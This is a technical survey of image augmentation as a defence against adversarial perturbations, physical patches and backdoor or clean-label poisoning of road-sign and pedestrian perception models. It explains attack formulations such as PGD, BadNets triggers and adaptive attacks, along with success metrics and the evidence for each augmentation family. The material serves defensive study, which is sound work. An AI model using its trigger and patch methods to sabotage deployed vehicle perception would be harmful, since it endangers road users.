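# Image augmentation as a defence against adversarial and poisoning attacks on perception models

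## Perception models, the attacks on them, and how success is measured

A perception model is software that turns sensor data, mostly camera images, into labels, boxes or outlines that other software can act on. Driver-assistance systems use such models to recognise road signs and pedestrians, and armed forces use them to pick out vehicles. Image augmentation means making altered copies of a model's training images. The copies may be flipped, blurred, cropped, blended with one another, or changed in whatever way most increases the model's error. Engineers use augmentation mainly because it improves accuracy on ordinary images. Whether it also protects a model against an attacker depends a good deal on what the attacker can tamper with, at what stage, and how failure is measured.

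Perception failures matter most where nobody checks the model's output. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) describes how perception in an autonomous vehicle feeds planning and control with little or no human oversight, so an error in an image model can affect the steering and brakes.

### What the models take in and put out

An image classifier gives a picture a score for every class on a fixed list, and the highest-scoring class is its answer. An object detector must also locate each object. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. The detector first produces many candidate boxes, each with coordinates, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain an object) and a score for each class. It multiplies objectness by class score to get a confidence,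 and drops candidates below a confidence threshold. It then removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the more confident of two boxes that overlap too much. Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

Training sets the model's internal parameters, written θ. Someone collects N images $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, and a loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the output $F(x_i,\theta)$ lies from the answer. Training then looks for

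$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The label $y_i$ is a single class for a classifier and a list of boxes, each with a class, for a detector. The detector's loss penalises wrong positions as well as wrong classes.

### Attacks at inference

The US standards body NIST (2025) sorts attacks by stage: some happen while the model is training, others after deployment. An attacker at the later stage cannot change θ, only the picture. The altered picture is an adversarial example, and in its plainest form the attacker's problem is

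$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta,\theta),\,y\big).$$

Here δ is the change and ε is the perturbation budget. The norm p determines what the budget limits. Under $\ell_\infty$, no single colour value may change by more than ε, and at ε = 8 on the usual 0–255 scale the picture looks unchanged to most people. $\ell_2$ limits the overall size of the change, and $\ell_0$ limits the number of altered pixels. An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead. The standard solver, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes how the loss responds to each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that helps the attack, brings the result back within the budget, and repeats.

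A small change over the whole image is easy to make in a file but harder to make on a street. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed, full-size speed-limit signs with perturbations tailored to be hard to notice. The perturbations covered only the signs, not the rest of the camera frame, yet the signs consistently misled a commercial car's perception system in real driving.

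An adversarial patch gives up on subtlety. The attacker may paint anything, but only inside one region, which a mask M marks with ones:

$$x_{adv} = x\odot(1-M) + \xi\odot M.$$

The pattern ξ has to keep working across distances, angles and lighting, so attackers commonly use augmentation themselves, optimising the pattern over many random transformations of the scene (a method called expectation over transformation). In the best-known attack on road signs, which NIST recounts, Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier err by putting black and white stickers on a real sign. A printed clothing texture spreads the pattern across a garment, so that some of it faces the camera whichever way the wearer turns. The closest equivalent for a sign is a poster over its whole face, which *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) treats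 alongside sticker patches.

### Attacks on the training data

Poisoning attacks happen earlier, before training. The attacker alters part of the training set, the victim trains on it as usual, and the learned parameters θ contain the fault from then on.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) planted a backdoor in a detector for US road signs, using a training set of 8,612 images with boxes and labels. The researchers pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto stop signs and relabelled those signs as speed limits. The trained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained on clean data, which is close enough to pass a validation test. However, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the class the attacker had tampered with, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. The researchers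 also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the model labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence.

That attack changes labels, so a person looking through the data could notice a stop sign marked as a speed limit. Clean-label poisoning alters images but leaves every label correct. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, consider it the more realistic scenario because the attacker needs access only to the images, though the changes must work without being noticed by people. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) reports a road-sign version that uses a faint sinusoidal pattern as the trigger. Adding the pattern to other signs at inference made the network classify several of them as "speed limit 50", most easily other speed-limit signs. The paper averages its success rates over only the seven most successfully attacked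 signs, so they overstate how well the attack works across all signs.

Other clean-label attacks have no trigger and target one chosen image. For example, an attacker could slightly alter a few dozen correctly labelled speed-limit pictures so that a model misreads the stop sign in one photograph of one junction but handles every other stop sign correctly. The remaining aim is to make the data useless for learning, which NIST classifies as an availability attack. If a public collection of sign images carried an invisible pattern for each class, a model could learn the patterns, score well on that collection, and fail on any sign without them. Both road examples are hypothetical.

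Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, write the poisoner's task as two problems, one inside the other:

$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i^{t},\theta(\Delta)),\,y_i^{adv}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_\theta\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

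The right-hand side is the victim's ordinary training on the altered images. The left-hand side is the attacker's goal, which is for each of T target images $x_i^t$ to receive the wrong label $y_i^{adv}$. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the permitted changes, which affect only a small number P of the N images. Solving this exactly would require training a new network for every candidate Δ, so attackers approximate the solution. One method, Witches' Brew, alters the poison images until the training step they induce points in the same direction as the step the attacker wants. A backdoor attacker skips the optimisation and chooses Δ by a fixed rule, such as pasting the square in a set position. For sabotage, the outer objective becomes the model's error on clean images in general.

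The poisoning rate is the share of training data the attacker has altered. It is hard to interpret unless it is clear whether the share is of one class or of the whole training set. Borgnia and colleagues use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, so poisoning 10% of one class means altering 500 images, or 1% of the training set.

### What an attacker wants from a detector

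An attack on a classifier can only cause a wrong label, but an attack on a detector can cause several kinds of error. An object can disappear from the output, it can keep its box but get the wrong class, or the detector can report an object where there is none. Liezenga and colleagues also list boxes in the wrong place and far too many boxes. Researchers who study road signs usually refer to hiding and appearing attacks.

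The test for a successful attack depends on the attacker's goal. For misclassification, *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on backdoors in detectors, counts an image as a success if at least one box is labelled with the attacker's class, excluding objects that actually belong to that class. For global disappearance, it requires the detector to miss every object in the image. Readers therefore need to know the goal to interpret a detector's "attack success rate".

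### Counting success

If a classifier correctly labels 950 of 1,000 photographs of road signs, its clean accuracy is 95%. If an attacker then perturbs all 1,000 with PGD at ε = 8 and the classifier still labels 570 correctly, its robust accuracy is 57% under that attack and that budget. A stronger attack might well lower it.

The attack success rate (ASR) for the same experiment is less settled because definitions differ. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, defines it as the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the total number of adversarial examples. If any wrong answer counts as a success, that gives 430 out of 1,000, or 43%. Many evaluations leave out pictures the model already had wrong before the attack. Leaving out the 50 such pictures here gives 380 out of 950, or 40%. If the attacker wanted the answer "speed limit 50" and got it 190 times, the rate is 19% with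 those 50 pictures included or 20% without them.

For detectors the usual score is average precision (AP). A predicted box is a hit if it has the right class and its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5. Precision P is the share of boxes that are hits, and recall R is the share of true objects that the boxes hit. AP goes down the list of boxes in order of confidence and adds up the area under the precision–recall curve:

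$$AP=\sum_i (R_{i+1}-R_i)\,P_{i+1}.$$

Suppose a scene has four pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes, ranked by confidence, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. Each correct box raises recall by a quarter, and the precision at those three boxes is 1, 1 and 3/4, so the average precision (AP) is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.69. The mean of AP over classes is mAP, and a common variant also averages over intersection-over-union (IoU) thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

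Now the attacker adds a patch to each of the three pedestrians the detector had found. The detector then draws two boxes on each person, one over the top 40% of the body and one over the bottom 40%. Each box has an IoU of 0.4 with the true box, too low to count as a hit, so there are no hits and six false alarms, and AP is zero. Cao and colleagues define ASR as one minus hits divided by true objects. If the three earlier detections serve as the truth, as is usual in this work, ASR is 100%, even though the detector still puts boxes on all three people.

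Cao and colleagues found this pattern with a published patch attack: mAP was near zero across their example images, yet no person went completely undetected. They argue that a car would still brake if it detected only half of a pedestrian, and they propose counting an attack on an image as successful only if at least one person has no predicted box touching them. This seems a better test of danger to pedestrians, but it can understate the danger, because a stray box that touches only a person's shoe counts as detecting that person.

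Backdoors show the same gap between lost mAP and lost detections. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) re-tested an older disappearance backdoor on the FCOS detector and measured an mAP of 4.89 on images with the trigger, although only 28.65% of the objects went undetected. *Fluently Lying* (2026) compares the percentage of mAP lost with the percentage of detections lost and reports a gap of 63 points under a full-image perturbation at ε = 8. It also claims that mAP and detections fall together on conventional neural-network detectors. The patch and FCOS results make this doubtful as a general rule, so papers claiming that objects disappear should report how many go undetected.

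The measured success of an attack also depends on the unit of counting. Suppose an image has five pedestrians and an attack removes every trace of four. The attack has an 80% success rate if each pedestrian is counted separately. It fails under the *DETOUR* rule for global disappearance, because one person remains, but succeeds outright under the rule Cao and colleagues propose.

Wang and colleagues tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial vehicle models, and 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate model and vehicle had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. They attribute much of the difference to spatial memorization, a design in which the car remembers a detected sign until it has passed it. A hiding attack must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing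 attack, which makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, needs to work only once. For example, if there are ten such moments and they are independent (a simplification), a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds in 35% of passes, while an appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds in 65%.

This makes it less surprising that *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports 97% success on commercial vehicles. Its attack made a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign appear on the dashboard. The two percentages do not contradict each other, because the cars and the attack differ from those in the earlier study, and the tests took place on one sunny afternoon with ten passes per scenario.

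### Where augmentation can act, and the attacker who knows about it

A defender can augment images while training a model from scratch. A defender who has downloaded a trained model can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of trusted images, and augment those. A defender can also transform each image at inference, before the model processes it. Adversarial training is a training-time option in which the altered copies are adversarial examples with their correct labels.

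In symbols, augmentation during training puts a random transformation τ inside the victim's half of the two-level problem:

$$\theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_\theta\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(\tau(x_i+\Delta_i),\theta),\,\tau(y_i)\big).$$

The augmentation τ must also be applied to the label, because flipping an image moves its bounding boxes. A poison computed for training without augmentation may no longer work when the victim trains with τ, but the attacker can include τ when computing the poison. This is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. Borgnia and colleagues build one by crafting the poison on a network trained with the victim's augmentations. At inference, an adaptive attacker maximises the expected loss over the defender's random transformations, which requires knowing their distribution but not which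 transformation will be drawn.

An attack adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than one that is not. Borgnia and colleagues also tested adding noise to the training gradients, a defence that is not augmentation. The stronger of two noise settings cut the success rate of a targeted poisoning attack from 90% to 1%, but the adaptive version of the attack succeeded 40% of the time. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attackers and later broken by stronger attacks, and it calls for evaluation against strong adaptive attacks.

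Tests should also measure the model's final output, because a defence can find the patch and still leave the detector with the wrong answer. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) criticises earlier studies that judged a defence only by how accurately it located the patch. It uses average precision (AP) and attack success rate (ASR) as its core measures and includes adaptive attacks.

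## The image augmentation techniques and what each does to an attack

The random transformation τ that a defender applies to training images can be almost any operation that leaves them recognisable. In a poisoning attack, it may damage the planted pattern before the model learns it. It can help against an attack at inference only if training with it has changed which features the model relies on.

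The effect of augmentation also depends on what the attacker's trigger looks like. *DEEPSWEEP* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a study of augmentation against backdoors, sorts triggers into local patterns, such as a white square in a corner; global patterns, such as a dim watermark across the whole picture; invisible perturbations; and semantic triggers, which are ordinary things in the scene, such as a green car or a particular pair of glasses. Its defence excludes semantic triggers. A green car is still a green car after flipping or blurring, and hardly any image operation other than a colour change would remove the trigger.

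### Geometric operations

Flipping, cropping, shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating an image move its pixels and leave their values roughly as they were. The main parameter is usually a range, from which the software draws a random amount for each copy. *FENCEBOX* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical combination called stochastic affine transformation. It shifts the image by up to 16% of its side in each direction, rotates it by up to 4 degrees and rescales it by a factor between 0.84 and 1.16. It then crops the result, or pads it with black, to restore the original size. FenceBox's random crop keeps a window between 66% and 100% of the image's height and stretches it back to full size. FenceBox uses these operations to clean images at inference, but they work the same way in training. DeepSweep adds optical distortion, which magnifies the picture more towards its edges,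 so straight lines there bow inwards.

Such changes normally leave an image's class label correct. In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) point out that ordinary augmentation assumes this, and that choosing safe changes requires knowledge of the data. For example, a horizontal flip turns a "turn right ahead" road sign into a "turn left ahead" sign.

Moving the boxes along with the pixels is easy for flips and shifts and messier for rotation, because most detectors use upright boxes. The software therefore draws a new upright box around the rotated corners of the old one. For a box of width w and height h turned by a small angle θ, the new box measures

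$$w' = w\cos\theta + h\sin\theta,\qquad h' = w\sin\theta + h\cos\theta.$$

Rotating an image by 10 degrees enlarges a pedestrian's bounding box from 40 by 100 pixels to about 57 by 105. The box's area grows by half while the person stays the same size, so a detector trained on many such boxes may learn to draw them too large.

Shifting an image rarely removes a small trigger from its corner. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so a 16% shift moves the picture by about five pixels at most. A shift alone would push a five-pixel square out of the frame in roughly 2% of draws, and otherwise the square moves or is partly cut off. Moving the trigger still weakens the attack if the model has learned to respond to it in only one place. In DeepSweep, Qiu and colleagues transformed images at inference on models that already had a backdoor, and stochastic affine transformation alone cut one corner trigger's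 success rate from 98% to 25%. Using the same shift in training could help the attacker, since a model that is trained on the trigger in many places may learn to recognise it anywhere.

A sinusoidal pattern across the whole image keeps its spacing when the image is shifted or flipped, so geometric changes should have little effect on it. An adversarial perturbation depends on exact alignment with the pixels, so resampling probably weakens one that the attacker computed without accounting for it. Resampling is less likely to weaken adversarial patches, because attackers already optimise them over random sizes and angles.

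### Colour and contrast

Colour augmentation changes pixel values and leaves positions alone, so boxes stay where they are. *TPH-YOLOv5* (2021), which describes a detector for drone footage, varies hue, saturation and value (roughly, brightness) alongside the usual geometric changes. Contrast changes often use a gamma curve, which maps a pixel value v between 0 and 255 to

$$v' = 255\left(\frac{v}{255}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

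A γ below 1 brightens the image and a γ above 1 darkens it. DeepSweep uses 0.6 and 2.6.

This kind of curve weakens a faint pattern in shadow but strengthens it in bright areas like a white sign or the sky. If an attacker adds 8 to certain pixels, then at γ = 2.6 the difference between 50 and 58 shrinks to less than 2, while the difference between 200 and 208 grows to nearly 15.

Varying the hue changes a visible trigger's colour but does not remove the trigger. It might stop a model from associating a backdoor with the yellow of a Post-it note, though the model could still learn the square shape. Hue changes can also cause errors, because a model sometimes needs colour to classify an image correctly. A large change turns the red border of a European speed-limit sign blue, and round blue signs give a different kind of instruction.

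### Compression and reduced bit depth

Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value down to one of a few levels. Keeping b of the usual 8 bits gives

$$v' = 2^{8-b}\left\lfloor \frac{v}{2^{8-b}} \right\rfloor.$$

At b = 3 the levels are 32 apart. If pixel values are evenly spread, a perturbation of 8 disappears in three quarters of the pixels and becomes a change of 32 in the rest, so the average change is still 8. The attacker loses fine control over individual pixels, which may or may not be enough to stop the attack.

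JPEG compression splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of patterns ranging from smooth (low-frequency) to rapidly alternating (high-frequency), and rounds the strength of each pattern. A quality setting controls the rounding, which is generally coarser for the high-frequency patterns. An invisible trigger or an adversarial perturbation made of fine detail should therefore lose strength, while a smooth watermark or a printed patch should pass through almost unchanged.

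Rounding also obstructs the attacker's calculations, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD needs a nonzero gradient to follow. In FenceBox, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can substitute an approximate gradient for the missing one. Compression leaves classes and boxes unchanged but removes fine detail, which matters most for small or distant objects.

### Noise, blur and weather

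Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation σ, to each pixel. Like an adversarial perturbation, it is a small change spread over the image, but it almost never points in the particular direction an attacker would choose. A model can therefore tolerate much more random noise than adversarial perturbation, and the noise is less suited to countering attacks than the similarity suggests. Strong noise also reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured a test error of 5.53% both without noise and at σ = 0.05, rising to 6.41% at σ = 0.1 and 7.16% at σ = 0.2.

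Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood, and a wider neighbourhood gives a stronger blur. A median filter uses the middle value instead, which removes isolated odd pixels but is less effective on solid shapes. For example, a five-by-five median filter applied to a five-by-five white square on a dark background leaves a diamond of 13 white pixels. In DeepSweep, a median filter combined with a gamma curve cut the success rate of the same corner trigger from 98% to 29%, again at inference.

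Weather effects add fog, rain, snow or glare to an image. Ofori-Oduro and Amer's *Defending Object Detection Models against Image Distortions* uses fifteen distortions, including snow, fog, frost, JPEG compression and several kinds of noise and blur, all of which keep the original labels. Adding distorted copies equal in number to half the clean training set raised a YOLOv4 detector's average accuracy under the distortions by 10.11 points but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 1.32 points.

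Their own method avoids most of that loss. For each copy, it selects 75% of the pixels and replaces each with a value drawn from the spread of values that pixel takes across 100 distorted versions of the image. The remaining pixels stay clean. YOLOv4's mAP under distortion rose from 52.48 to 62.02, while its clean mAP stayed at 83.3. Nobody optimised those distortions against the detector, so the gain is evidence of robustness to fog and poor cameras, but not of protection against PGD.

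### Erasing

*Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017) introduced cutout, which blanks a contiguous section of each training image. It adds almost no training time, because the computer can do it while loading the data. In *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017), Zhong, Zheng and colleagues fill a random rectangle with random values. The main parameter in both methods is the size of the erased area. When Yun, Han and colleagues tested cutout against their own method in *CutMix* (2019), they used a cutout square covering a quarter of the image.

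The class label stays the same. In a detector's training set, the square may completely hide a small pedestrian while the bounding box remains. The detector then learns to predict a person where none is visible. A sensible pipeline drops boxes that are mostly covered.

Erasing removes a trigger only when the erased area covers it. If the centre of a 16-pixel square can fall anywhere in a 32-pixel image, the square completely covers a five-pixel trigger in the corner in one copy out of 16, and leaves at least part of it visible in the other 15.

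The evidence that cutout helps against patches is stronger, though incomplete. A patch hides part of the object and also adds strong features of its own. Training on partly hidden objects prepares a model for the hiding. Yun and colleagues confirmed this by blanking either the centre or the border of test images, and cutout clearly reduced errors in both cases. They did not put an adversarial pattern in the blanked area, so the effect on a real patch remains a hypothesis.

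### Mixing images

#### Mixup

Mixup blends two whole training images and their labels:

$$x' = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2,\qquad y' = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2.$$

At λ = 0.7, a stop sign blended with a speed-limit sign gets the label "70% stop, 30% speed limit". The software draws a new λ for each pair from a Beta(α, α) distribution, where α sets the strength of the blending. At α = 1, every λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. At α = 0.2, about two thirds of draws give one image at least 90% of the weight. Zhang and colleagues found that values of α from 0.1 to 0.4 worked best on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and that large values made the model underfit. They used α = 1 on CIFAR-10.

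Mixup dilutes a planted trigger by blending the poisoned image with another image. If the poisoned image has a weight of λ = 0.7, a trigger that adds 8 to certain pixels adds only 5.6. Mixup also reduces the weight of the attacker's label by the same factor, so the model could in principle still learn a weaker link between the trigger and the label, but Borgnia and colleagues found that mixup and CutMix substantially weaken poisoning.

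Zhang and colleagues also tested mixup against non-malicious label errors by replacing 20% of CIFAR-10's training labels at random. By the end of ordinary training, the network had memorised nearly all of the wrong labels, and its test error was 16.6%. With mixup at α = 8, it fitted few of them, and its test error was 6.4%. Mixup should also help against attacks that flip labels without a pattern. Backdoors are harder to defend against because their wrong labels follow a rule that the network can learn.

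Mixup's effect on adversarial examples depends heavily on the attack. Zhang and colleagues first used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the kind PGD repeats, at ε = 4 on ImageNet. Mixup reduced the error rate from 90.7% to 75.2%. When they repeated the step ten times, the error rate was 99.9% without mixup and 99.6% with it. Under the repeated attack, mixup had a slightly higher top-five error than ordinary training (95.8% against 93.4%), where an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the model's top five guesses. The repeated-attack results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that mixup models are significantly more robust to white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model.

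Mixup can also shift the answer a model converges to. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) proves this with a single input that is either −1 or +1. The label is positive a quarter of the time at −1 and three quarters of the time at +1, and an ordinary logistic model matches those frequencies exactly. Mixup adds points in between, whose average labels lie on a straight line. The logistic curve is S-shaped, so fitting those points flattens it. The bias in this example is trivial. With equal numbers of examples at the two inputs, the prediction at +1 falls from 75% to about 74.8%.

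#### CutMix

CutMix replaces a rectangle of one image with the same rectangle from another:

$$x' = M\odot x_1 + (1-M)\odot x_2,\qquad y' = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2.$$

The mask M is 1 where the first image stays and 0 inside the rectangle. λ is again drawn from Beta(α, α), and Yun and colleagues set α = 1. For an image of width W and height H, the rectangle measures $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ by $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, so it covers a share 1−λ of the area. On a 224-pixel square image, λ = 0.75 gives a square 112 pixels wide and a label that is one quarter the second class. The label depends on the rectangle's area and not its content, so a rectangle of that size showing only sky from a photograph of a stop sign still makes the label one quarter stop sign.

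Much of CutMix's gain in ordinary accuracy comes from mixing the labels. On CIFAR-100, CutMix reduced test error from 16.45% to 14.47%. When Yun and colleagues instead gave each composite only the label of the image that filled more of it, error fell only to 15.89%.

CutMix affects a corner trigger differently than mixup does. If the pasted rectangle includes the trigger, the trigger appears in the new image at full strength, but the attacker's label is weighted only by the rectangle's share of the image. If a rectangle from a clean image covers the trigger, the trigger disappears, but most of the wrong label may remain. Both cases make the link between trigger and label less reliable, which plausibly explains the poisoning results. When the trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image, parts of it remain after CutMix.

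Yun and colleagues also attacked ImageNet models with FGSM. Accuracy under attack was 8.2% with ordinary training, 11.5% with cutout, 24.4% with mixup and 31.0% with CutMix. They did not report results for an iterative attack such as PGD. Mixup's gain disappeared under an iterative attack, so CutMix's lead should be treated as weak evidence of robustness until someone shows that it holds under PGD.

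#### Mixing for detectors

Mixup blends class scores, but a detector's lists of boxes can't be blended the same way. *Bag of Freebies for Training Object Detection Neural Networks* (2019) overlays two images without changing their geometry and keeps all the boxes from both. It draws the mixing weight λ from Beta(1.5, 1.5), which favours middling values, so objects from both images usually remain visible. *Mixup Regularization for Region Proposal based Object Detectors* (2020) argues that this discards mixup's central idea, because a pedestrian blended in at 20% strength gets the same full-strength box as one at 80%. Any smoothing that mixup gives a classifier may therefore not carry over to a detector.

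A classifier pretrained with mixup can be a worse starting point for a detector than one pretrained without it. Yun and colleagues pretrained networks on ImageNet and then fine-tuned them as Faster R-CNN detectors. The mAP was 75.6 after ordinary pretraining, 73.9 after mixup and 76.7 after CutMix. They suggest that blended images are locally ambiguous and push the network to concentrate on small regions.

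Mosaic, which *YOLOv4* (2020) introduced, combines four training images, so that objects appear outside their normal surroundings. *Class Imbalance in Object Detection* (2024) describes dividing a canvas into four quadrants, filling each with a random crop of one image, and converting every bounding box to the canvas's coordinates. Where a seam cuts through an object, *Research on Mosaic Image Data Enhancement for Overlapping Ship Targets* (2021) crops or discards its bounding box. The main parameter is how often to apply mosaic. *CP2M* (2025) applies it to each sample with a set probability, and *YOLO-ELA* (2024) switches it off at the 90th epoch to help training converge.

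Mosaic augmentation can move a trigger from the corner of a photograph to near the middle of the combined image, or crop it out. This should weaken a backdoor that depends on the trigger's position in the frame, but do much less against a sticker on an object, because the sticker moves with the object.

Copy-paste takes objects from one image, rescales them at random and pastes them into another. The software must copy each object's class label and bounding box too, and trim or delete the boxes of anything it covers. Clean cut-outs require an outline of each object, which is laborious to draw by hand. *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* (2020) reports accuracy gains on two standard benchmarks, COCO and LVIS, with no added training computation. Copy-paste could break a false association between an object and its background, including one planted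 by an attacker. It would not remove a sticker on the object, because the sticker would be copied too.

### Frequency-based noise

Ordinary noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Auxiliary Fourier-basis augmentation (AFA) adds a regular wave instead, with a separate random frequency f and direction ω for each colour channel. In simplified form, for an image M pixels wide,

$$x'(u,v) = x(u,v) + a\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f\,(u\cos\omega + v\sin\omega)}{M}\right),\qquad f\sim\mathcal{U}[1,M].$$

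The most important parameter is the strength a, and the labels do not change. The added wave closely resembles the faint sinusoidal trigger that researchers have planted in road-sign data. One hypothesis is that a model trained on such waves in every class is less likely to associate one of them with "speed limit 50". A strong trigger at one fixed frequency might still stand out.

Kuiper (2024), in *Evaluating Auxiliary Frequency-basis Augmentation under adversarial attacks*, tested AFA against adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 models at a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255 (8 on the 0–255 scale). AFA raised accuracy from 59.19% to 76.92% against the Square Attack, which searches at random without using the model's gradients, although Kuiper allowed the attack few queries. Against AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, including gradient-based ones, accuracy was 0.00% without AFA and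 0.27% with it. AFA lowered clean accuracy by about half a point. Kuiper describes a consistent improvement, and there is one at smaller budgets, but at this budget an attacker who knows the model still succeeds almost every time.

### Generated and simulated images

Generative models and simulators can produce entirely new images. A simulator records the position of every object, so each image comes with exact bounding boxes, but someone still has to label or check the output of a text-to-image model. Style transfer repaints an existing photograph in the style of another picture and keeps its layout, so the original labels still apply. In Ofori-Oduro and Amer's comparison, style transfer raised YOLOv4's mAP under the fifteen distortions by 7.96 points without reducing accuracy on clean images.

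Repainting destroys surface texture, so it might weaken a faint trigger and make a model less dependent on the textures that printed patches exploit. Adding entirely new images dilutes the poisoned ones. For example, adding 50,000 trustworthy images to a set of 50,000 in which 1% are poisoned halves the poisoning rate to 0.5%. This may achieve little, since a very small share of poisoned samples is enough to plant a backdoor, as Qiu and colleagues note in DeepSweep. The main drawbacks are the computing time and the risk that the images do not resemble what the camera will see.

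### Two catalogues: DeepSweep and AugLy

The number of operations grows quickly once engineers write them as software functions. DeepSweep's library contains 71:

- 22 affine transformations, such as flips, crops, rotation and grid distortion
- 16 compression or quantisation functions, such as JPEG and posterising
- 27 functions for noise or channel distortion, such as blur, colour jitter, rain and fog
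- 6 advanced transformations, originally designed against adversarial examples

The library has less variety than its total suggests, because flip, horizontal flip and vertical flip count as three functions, and there are seven kinds of crop. Its groups also don't reliably show what a function does to an attack. The library lists cutout under affine transformations, median filters under compression, and two of the crops under noise. Every function works on one image at a time, so mixup, CutMix, mosaic and copy-paste are missing. Generated images are also missing. A search selected six functions from this list for the defence.

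Papakipos and Bitton based their *AugLy* library on the edits that people make on social media. It has 34 image functions. Among general-purpose libraries, torchvision has 28, Albumentations has 54 and imgaug has 179. AugLy's distinctive functions overlay text or an emoji, or paste the picture into a screenshot. These functions can simulate an attack, since someone might add an emoji to a banned picture to get it past a filter. An emoji is a visible pattern in one region of the image, like an adversarial sticker on a road sign, but it hasn't been optimised to fool the model.

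Papakipos and Bitton applied AugLy's edits to samples of 250 images and recorded the drop in accuracy for three classifiers. The newest, EfficientNet-L2, was trained on the widest range of augmentations and held up best, except against blur and random noise, which its training had not included. Papakipos and Bitton conclude that training on augmented data builds defences against various attacks. However, the three models also differ in architecture, size and training data, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in robustness is due to augmentation. The test also included no edits optimised to fool a classifier.

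### Families, effects and costs

| Family | Operation | Label change | Attack disturbed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Move, resize, rotate or bend the image | Boxes move; flips can change a sign's class | Measured at inference: fixed corner trigger. Hypothesis: pixel-level perturbation | Loose or cut boxes |
| Colour and contrast | Change hue, saturation, brightness or gamma | None, unless colour defines the class | Hypothesis: colour-dependent trigger; uncertain for faint patterns | Loss of meaningful colour |
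| Compression and bit depth | Round pixel values or frequency strengths | None | Hypothesis: invisible trigger, pixel-level perturbation | Loss of fine detail |
| Noise, blur and weather | Add random values, smooth the image or overlay weather | None | Measured at inference: corner trigger, by median filter with gamma. Hypothesis: faint fine-grained pattern | Clean accuracy at high strength |
| Erasing | Blank or randomise a region | None; drop boxes that are mostly covered | Measured: blank occlusion, which is not an attack. Hypothesis: patch | Hidden objects that keep their labels |
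| Mixup | Blend two images | Classes mix by λ; detectors keep all boxes | Measured: poisoning, single-step perturbation. No useful gain against a repeated attack | Underfitting; weaker localisation |
| CutMix | Replace a rectangle with part of another image | Classes mix by area | Measured: poisoning, single-step perturbation | Labels that ignore the rectangle's content |
| Mosaic | Combine four cropped images | Boxes move; some need cropping or removal | Hypothesis: trigger tied to a place in the frame | Cut objects; unnatural scenes |
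| Copy-paste | Paste objects into another image | Adds boxes; trims covered ones | Hypothesis: trigger in the background | Object outlines |
| Frequency-based noise | Add a random wave to each colour channel | None | Measured: Square Attack; almost no gain against AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Hypothesis: sinusoidal trigger | About half a point of clean accuracy |
| Generated or simulated | Repaint images or create new ones | Style transfer keeps labels; simulators supply them; other images need labelling | Hypothesis: faint trigger, texture-based patch, diluted poisoning | Computing time; unrealistic images |

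## How an augmentation workflow is assembled for a detector

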